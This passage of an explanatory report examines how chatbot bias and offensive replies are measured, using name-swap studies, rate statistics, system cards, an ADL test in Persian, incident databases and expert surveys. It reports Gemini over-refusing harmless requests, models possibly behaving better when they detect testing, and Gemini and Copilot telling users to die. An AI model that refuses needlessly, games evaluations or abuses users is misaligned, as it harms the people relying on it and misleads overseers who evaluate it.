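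One strength of the design was that the names were removed before the rating, so the second model could not react to "Katz" and the difference had to come from what the first model had written. But the instructions encouraged stereotypes, because they told the first model to imagine itself as a novelist skilled at choosing names that suit a character's traits. The press accounts mention that religion was removed, but not whether occupations were. If the first model made more of the Jewish characters lawyers and surgeons, and the rater considered people in those jobs clever but cold, the stereotype might be partly about professions. Giving the rater the same biography twice, once under each name, would test whether the name changes how a model judges a person.

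An association inside a model affects nobody until it changes a reply, so it is not in itself discriminatory output. A single biography of a brilliant, aloof Ethan Katz is ordinary fiction, but the 252 biographies together are discriminatory output because they give people with Jewish names a colder character than others. How much that matters depends on the use. It is a cliché in a novel, but in a reference letter or an assessment of team fit, "competent but not likeable" could keep an applicant from getting a job, and the applicant would never see the letters written for other people.

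Gutman and Gilead warn that such associations often appear only when a particular prompt brings them out, which makes them hard to detect. They are also a plausible source of worse output, since the old stereotype of Jews as clever, powerful and cold is close to the conspiracy theories in Grok's posts of July 2025. The study does not establish that one leads to the other, and tests of how chatbots answer openly antisemitic claims do not measure these associations.

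### When the correction goes too far

A paired test can also show a model favouring the groups that developers set out to protect. In July 2026, users compared the AI Overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?" and found they differed in style. Katie Miller, a former press secretary to the American vice-president, called the result "peak woke", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Google replied that the summary seemed to be drawing on particular web pages for that search, that this did not happen with all queries, and that Gemini itself did not answer that way. It promised to investigate.

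People disagree about whether these two questions deserve the same answer. A Black patient may want a Black doctor because of bad experiences with doctors of other races, while a patient who accepts only white doctors is excluding groups that employers also long excluded. But neither search includes the patient's race or reasons, and a rule against choosing doctors by race applies to both. A summary could address both concerns by including the same question each time about why the patient has the preference.

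Google's explanation is plausible, since AI Overviews draw on web pages and people have probably written more sympathetic articles about the subject of one search than the other. But Google is still responsible for the summary. Search Engine Roundtable notes that Google was also claiming copyright in its search results at the time, which is hard to reconcile with blaming other people's websites for them.

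The adjectives in Hofmann's study suggest a subtler kind of over-correction. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive words, and their descriptions were more favourable than any researchers had recorded from people. "Musical" and "passionate" are compliments, but they are still generalisations about millions of people. A company that tested these models only by naming the group might conclude that they were biased in favour of Black people, even though the same models described writers of African American English as rude and suspicious.

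Google's best-known over-correction led Gemini to draw German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google responded in February 2024 by stopping the chatbot from generating images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

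Refusals can also be unequal. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* gives the example of jokes based on racial stereotypes, which a chatbot should refuse for every group if it refuses them for any. Equal refusals are easy to achieve but not always useful. A search engine that declined every question mentioning a nationality would pass a paired test, but it would be no help to someone who was alone with a dangerous person and mentioned a nationality in their question.

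## How often chatbots give offensive answers, and how serious they are

People who repeated the searches about nationalities could show that Google's AI Overviews sometimes treated groups unequally, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires counting both the bad answers and the total number of answers. Few available figures are based on both counts. Developers and outside groups mostly test models on prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, and incident databases contain only failures that became public.

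### What a rate is a share of

Migliarini and colleagues used software to check Grok's replies, and it flagged 0.09% of them. At that rate, a chatbot that sent ten million replies a day would have 9,000 flagged. A newspaper could print new examples every day even though the company could truthfully say that more than 99.9% of its replies had passed.

The rate per reply also differs from a user's chance of getting a bad reply. Someone who receives 20 replies a day gets 7,300 in a year. If bad replies were spread evenly among users, the software would flag six or seven of those. But most of Grok's flagged replies went to people who had asked for a rude persona or had been rude themselves, so a typical user might get none in a year while a few get dozens. A company could make its figure more useful by also reporting the share of users who received at least one bad reply.

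What users ask for can change the rate as much as the model does. Leaving aside unprompted abuse:

abusive replies = requests × share asking for abuse × share of those the chatbot grants

Suppose a chatbot gets ten million requests a day, 0.1% of them ask for an abusive reply, and it complies with 1% of those. It sends 100 abusive replies a day. If a craze raises the share of such requests to 1%, it sends 1,000 a day. A test of the model alone would miss this increase, because the model still complies with 1% of them.

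### Developers' own tests

Large developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing how they tested it and what they found. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in tests covering usage rules, users' wellbeing, child safety and bias. The model gave harmless replies to single harmful requests at a high rate, and it behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in longer conversations.

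In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without more unnecessary refusals. Some of the requests came from real use, and others were written by people trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 rarely refused harmless requests. Developers need to measure such refusals because a model can give fewer offensive answers simply by refusing more requests.

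Customers can use these comparisons to check whether a new model is worse than the old one. The comparisons give little indication of how often either model produces hateful answers, since two models with the same result could both be good or both be bad. A combined score for many kinds of harm can also hide a change in one of them. For example, if a model gets better at refusing to help with fraud but worse at refusing to tell racist jokes, its overall score might stay the same.

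Even a perfect score leaves room for many failures. Suppose a model's true failure rate on a certain kind of prompt is p. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to exp(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

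| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in ten million replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A developer that tried 1,000 prompts and saw no hateful reply could rule out a rate much above 3 in 1,000, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000. Small differences between models are also hard to interpret. If one model gives hateful replies to 3 of 1,000 prompts and its successor gives them to 6, the increase could easily be due to chance.

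The last column of the table applies only if the test prompts resemble what users send. Developers choose difficult prompts, so the failure rate is probably lower in ordinary use than on the test. It could be higher in situations the test leaves out. A test made up of single requests doesn't include a hostile thread on X, and the developer may not have tested the model with the system prompt that a toy company or parcel firm gives it.

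A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Six days after OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI told readers to consider the results together with evidence that the model can notice when it is being evaluated. The warning concerns tests of whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended, but the same reasoning applies to tests for hateful output.

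### A test in English and Persian

In July 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. ADL researchers put eight prompts to the chatbots in two languages, one of them Persian, and collected 800 replies, according to the Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. They ran the test between 9 and 30 March, during that year's war with Iran. In separate prompts, they asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism and whether the United States was "acting as a puppet for Zionists".

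All four chatbots were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Nearly every English answer to the first question acknowledged that Iran spreads antisemitism, while Persian answers tended to excuse the government or soften the claim. In one Persian answer, the chatbot wrote only that many observers think the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes in Iran's official media is sometimes blurred.

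The ADL also asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a derogatory term in Persian. The chatbots' Persian replies rarely mentioned antisemitism and treated the question as political science. Gemini replied that analysts usually judge states by their interests and military strategies, and that the term came mostly from religious or historical writing.

These replies contain no slurs, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass them. The ADL was testing whether a chatbot rejects a prejudiced premise, which is a higher standard than not insulting anyone. A chatbot that discusses "Jewlike" behaviour as a normal topic makes the insult seem respectable, without telling the user what is wrong with it. But an evasive answer is less serious than Grok's praise of Hitler, and a score that counted both as failures would hide the difference.

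People could also disagree about how to score replies to some of the prompts. For example, the ADL asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war. A chatbot could discuss Israel's influence on American policy without endorsing a conspiracy theory about Jews, but people with different views of the war might disagree about which replies endorsed one. To check how much the scores depend on the ADL's own view, Persian speakers with differing politics could rate the replies independently. They could also read all the replies translated into one language, so that they did not know which had been in Persian.

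The number of replies makes the test look more precise than it is. If the ADL divided them evenly, it had about 100 replies from each chatbot in each language, but they all answered the same eight prompts. Replies to one prompt resemble each other. A standard correction gives the number of independent replies that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of replies, m is the number per prompt, and ρ measures how alike replies to the same prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With n = 100, m = 12.5 and a moderate ρ of 0.5, the effective number of replies is about 15. That is enough to detect a large gap between languages but not to rank four chatbots whose scores are close. All four chatbots show the gap, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

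The chatbots' citations point to one possible cause. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English replies and none in its Persian ones, which suggests that in Persian it searched the web less, or not at all, and relied more on what it had learned in training. Grok did cite sources, but they included a *Star Trek* fan account and an account that seemed to impersonate the Ayatollah.

Developers could easily miss a gap between languages if they look only at the overall average. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are in Persian and 1% of those are offensive, compared with 0.1% in all other languages. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1%, or about 0.12%. Replies in Persian are ten times as likely to be offensive, but they raise the overall rate by only about a fifth.

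### Samples of real conversations

Sampling actual replies at random avoids having to choose realistic prompts. The rates from existing samples still vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Users flagged about 0.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate, while paid judges objected to 1.1%. OpenAI also found a rate of about 0.1% for ChatGPT, but it counted harmful stereotypes that appeared when it changed a user's name. The similar percentages for Grok, BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT are therefore a coincidence and don't show that the products are equally offensive.

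Software has to do most of the searching in a large sample, and its mistakes matter more when offensive replies are rare. If 100 of a million replies are hateful, a classifier that detects 90% of hateful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 90 hateful replies and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags are correct, and counting every flag as a hateful reply would give about eleven times the true rate.

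If people read all the flagged replies, they can remove the false alarms, as the researchers who studied Grok's posts could have done. They must also read some of the unflagged replies to find out what the software missed. Suppose they read 10,000 of those at random and find nothing hateful. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the unflagged replies could still be hateful, or about 300 in the whole million. The true total would then be between 90 and 390, so they would know the rate only to within a factor of about four.

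Without any software, people would have to read an even larger sample, roughly 96,000 replies, to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 20% either way. The precision depends on how many offensive replies they find, and a sample of that size would contain only about 96.

Developers are in the best position to measure how often chatbots give offensive answers and how serious those answers are, since they hold the conversations, though reading them raises privacy questions. Outsiders mostly have to use public posts or conversations that users choose to share. Public posts on X include the trolling that draws attention but leave out private chats with companions and toys. Users may share a private conversation because the chatbot behaved strangely, or withhold one because they are embarrassed by what they typed.

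### What incident records count

Incident databases record harms that somebody has reported. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three such databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. To find out whether companies had warned investors about such harms, they focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies that had filed reports with the American securities regulator both before and after the incident.

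Of these 1,901, the researchers classed 203, or about 11%, as representational harm, which covers discrimination and toxic content that affect a group of people or society, unless the harm is economic. This is the study's closest figure for the share involving offensive and discriminatory output, but it includes systems that are not chatbots, such as facial recognition software that assigned more negative emotions to the faces of Black basketball players. It also leaves out toxic content aimed at one person, such as a chatbot's threat to its user.

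The choice of companies affects the shares considerably. Deliberate misuse of AI makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, often because the record of a scam names no company. Failures of AI systems to work safely make up 13% of the full set and 30% of the smaller one. The smaller set also excludes private firms, including OpenAI and X. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the set except Alphabet, Google's parent. Without X, the 11% doesn't include Grok's public posts, which are some of the best-known examples of offensive output.

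The researchers count incidents rather than individual replies. An incident is a single harmful event or a continuing episode, together with any later lawsuits and investigations. The hundreds of posts that Grok published on 8 July 2025 would therefore count as one incident, and so would a single threatening message in a private chat. A reply that nobody posted or reported would not count.

Media coverage determines much of what enters the incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those from large companies in the English-speaking world. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, less than 2%.

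Journalists' interest also changes over time. The study includes 141 cases of representational harm from the eight years before 2024, or about 18 a year, and 62 since then, or about 23 a year. Chatbot use grew far more than that. Bad replies may have become rarer as a share of all replies, but the press may also have lost interest in them. The first time a search engine insulted a user, it was widely reported, but a similar insult might not be now.

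Other counts agree only roughly on how common toxic content is among incidents. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, toxic content has made up a growing share of discrimination and toxicity incidents since 2020, while the share involving unfair discrimination has fallen. The AI Incident Database, one of the three that Allmendinger and colleagues used, lists 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and 253 in which a system lacked ability or reliability. That list has five types, the smallest with 84 incidents, and toxic content is not one of them. The number of toxic incidents could still be small even if their share is growing, and neither source includes the number of harmless replies.

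Companies now mention such risks more often in their reports to investors, but they do not give rates. Before 2024, companies did not disclose the relevant type of risk, either before or after the event, in 120 of the 141 cases of representational harm. Since then, they have not done so in 2 of 62 cases. In its January 2024 annual report, Alphabet warned that its AI work could create risks from "harmful content". Later that year, its chatbot told a student to die. In its next annual report, Alphabet added the violation of publicity rights to the same list of risks but did not change the wording about harmful content.

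### Two hostile replies

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student was using Gemini for homework about the challenges that ageing adults face. The conversation began normally, but Gemini then called the student "a waste of time and resources" and "a burden on society", and wrote "Please die. Please", according to the incident record that Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce. The student said the message frightened them for more than a day.

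Google said that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this one had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. But the reply was fluent and its meaning was clear, so "nonsensical" describes it poorly. Google's statement also doesn't explain why a homework question led to a threat. People often discuss old age in terms of burdens on society, so the model may have taken the phrase from the subject, but that would not explain why it applied the phrase to the student.

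Nine months earlier, a Reddit user had asked Microsoft's Copilot not to use emojis, explaining that they had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and that emojis would cause them "extreme pain". Copilot used one anyway. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that it apologised for the accident, then used emojis three more times. It then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died, or whether they had PTSD.

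The reply fits experimental findings that models tend to continue a bad start. Copilot probably used emojis by habit. Once the reply contained an apology followed by another emoji, it read like someone taunting the user, which made the cruel sentences a likely continuation. This explanation is a guess, since Microsoft did not publish an analysis of the model's behaviour.

Microsoft said users had deliberately tried to fool Copilot into giving such responses. It had strengthened its filters, and said the behaviour was limited to "a small number of prompts" that people would not encounter in normal use. A small number of prompts could still produce many replies, because anyone can copy a prompt from Reddit. In its statement, Microsoft did not say how many people had received such replies or what share of attempts had succeeded.

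Its explanation is more plausible for the emoji request, which may have been a trap, than for another exchange that Davalos and Bass describe. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him he had a lot to live for, but in the same reply it suggested that he might not be "a valuable or worthy person" and ended with a devil emoji. Fraser denied doing anything sneaky. Whatever his purpose, he had used words that a suicidal person might use, and Copilot had no reliable way to rule out that he was suicidal.

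### What makes a reply serious

Both chatbots addressed their user directly. Insulting the user is usually more serious than insulting an absent politician, and it is worse still if the user is ill, very young or thinking of suicide. The user's condition matters as much as the wording, because a healthy tester may laugh at a sentence that would frighten someone with PTSD.

A larger audience can increase the harm or reduce it. Grok's posts about Hillsborough reached bereaved families who had never used Grok. A private reply hurts fewer people, but nobody else is there to object to it or notice that the user needs help. When the student and the Reddit user made their conversations public, many more people read the threats, but these readers knew the threats were a chatbot's failure, and the publicity led both companies to act.

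Whether the user asked for an offensive answer affects who is to blame more clearly than it affects how much harm the answer does. If Microsoft was right about the emoji request, the user was trying to provoke Copilot and may not have been hurt by the answer. The student using Gemini had asked for help with homework and got a threat. But users can also ask for abuse aimed at other people, as football fans did with Grok.

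Because of these differences, a single rate cannot describe a product. A chatbot that swears in 9,000 replies a day at its users' request may do less harm than one that encourages a single suicidal person to die. A company that reported only the total would have more reason to reduce swearing than to prevent encouragement of suicide, because swearing is easier to find and makes up nearly all of the count.

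### What 272 experts thought

Researchers use expert surveys to try to compare different harms on one scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' answers and reasons and could change their own, an approach known as the Delphi method. They rated only risks they knew about, and 58 claimed expertise in toxic content.

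The experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The researchers described each level for ten areas of harm, four of which appear here.

| Level | Toxic content | Unequal treatment | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most moderately offensive, such as slurs | None, or noticeable bias | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
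| Minor | Hate speech, or harmful falsehoods affecting thousands | Clear or systemic discrimination | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | Targeted harassment, or incitement affecting thousands | Widespread or institutionalised | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation | Systemic oppression | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
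| Catastrophic | Breakdown of society | Oppression worldwide | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The scale describes the total effect of a risk over five years, so it does not fit a single reply well. Its wording still shows what the researchers considered worse, since it ranks slurs with minor injuries and hate speech one level higher. Most of the incidents in this report would fall in the lowest two levels, though Grok's repeated posts about Will Stancil come closer to targeted harassment. Psychological harm is not one of the ten areas, so a user's panic attack would affect the rating only through the kind of content that caused it, or if an expert chose to count it as an injury.

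The experts did not rank toxic content among the five most severe risks, which included weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. But they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical measures against it. For toxic content, catastrophic harm would mean something like the breakdown of society or a million deaths.

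That figure is of very little use for judging rude chatbots, because the category also includes extremism, material showing the sexual abuse of children, and advice on how to harm people. One expert on the panel wrote that catastrophe from toxic content alone remained unlikely within five years and would require other failures, such as the collapse of institutions. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

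Average scores on this scale can also mislead, because each level covers losses about a hundred times larger than the one below it but adds only one point to the score. A risk with a 95% chance of being negligible and a 5% chance of being catastrophic averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.2 out of 5. A risk that is certain to be minor scores 2. The second looks worse, but its financial loss cannot exceed $1 million, whereas the first has an expected loss of at least $5 billion.

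The experts disagreed about who causes the problem. "Most toxic content comes from users prodding the AI," one wrote, adding that users are not "clueless victims". Grok's flagged replies largely fit that view. BlenderBot 3's records support a weaker version, since about two in five of its inappropriate messages came in conversations that did not look hostile. Reviews of Replika are evidence against that view, since hundreds of users complained of unwanted advances. The share of offensive output that users ask for evidently depends on the product, so a figure from X cannot establish the share for companion apps.

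Another expert mentioned evidence that Meta's AI had started erotic conversations with minors. A third put the main responsibility on the developers of specialised systems, who choose the training data and filters and can see the model's inner workings. Across nearly all 24 risks, the panel as a whole assigned high responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and at most moderate responsibility to users.

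### Evidence of harm to people

The experts' ratings reflect their judgement of harm and do not measure it. One expert wrote that toxic and unsafe content had already led to loss of life, but that category is so broad that the deaths may have followed dangerous advice rather than insults. The student reported being frightened, and one Replika reviewer reported panic attacks. These first-hand accounts establish that a chatbot's words can cause real distress, but they cannot show how often hostile replies do so, because people who were unaffected had less reason to write anything.

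To measure how hostile replies affect users' mood, a company could survey a random sample of users after their conversations and compare those who received a hostile reply with those who did not. The comparison would have to account for how users felt beforehand, because people who are already angry or distressed may be more likely to provoke hostility. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning volunteers to a polite or a rude chatbot. But researchers could not ethically let a chatbot tell a suicidal volunteer to die, so they could test only mild insults on healthy people, which would leave out the cases that matter most.

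Discriminatory output needs a different measure because the people it harms may feel no distress. Suppose 1,000 women follow a chatbot's advice to ask for lower salaries than men, and each earns $2,000 a year less as a result. Together they lose $2 million in the first year, but they would have no reason to report the advice. On the experts' scale, that loss is a substantial harm, while a slur is negligible.
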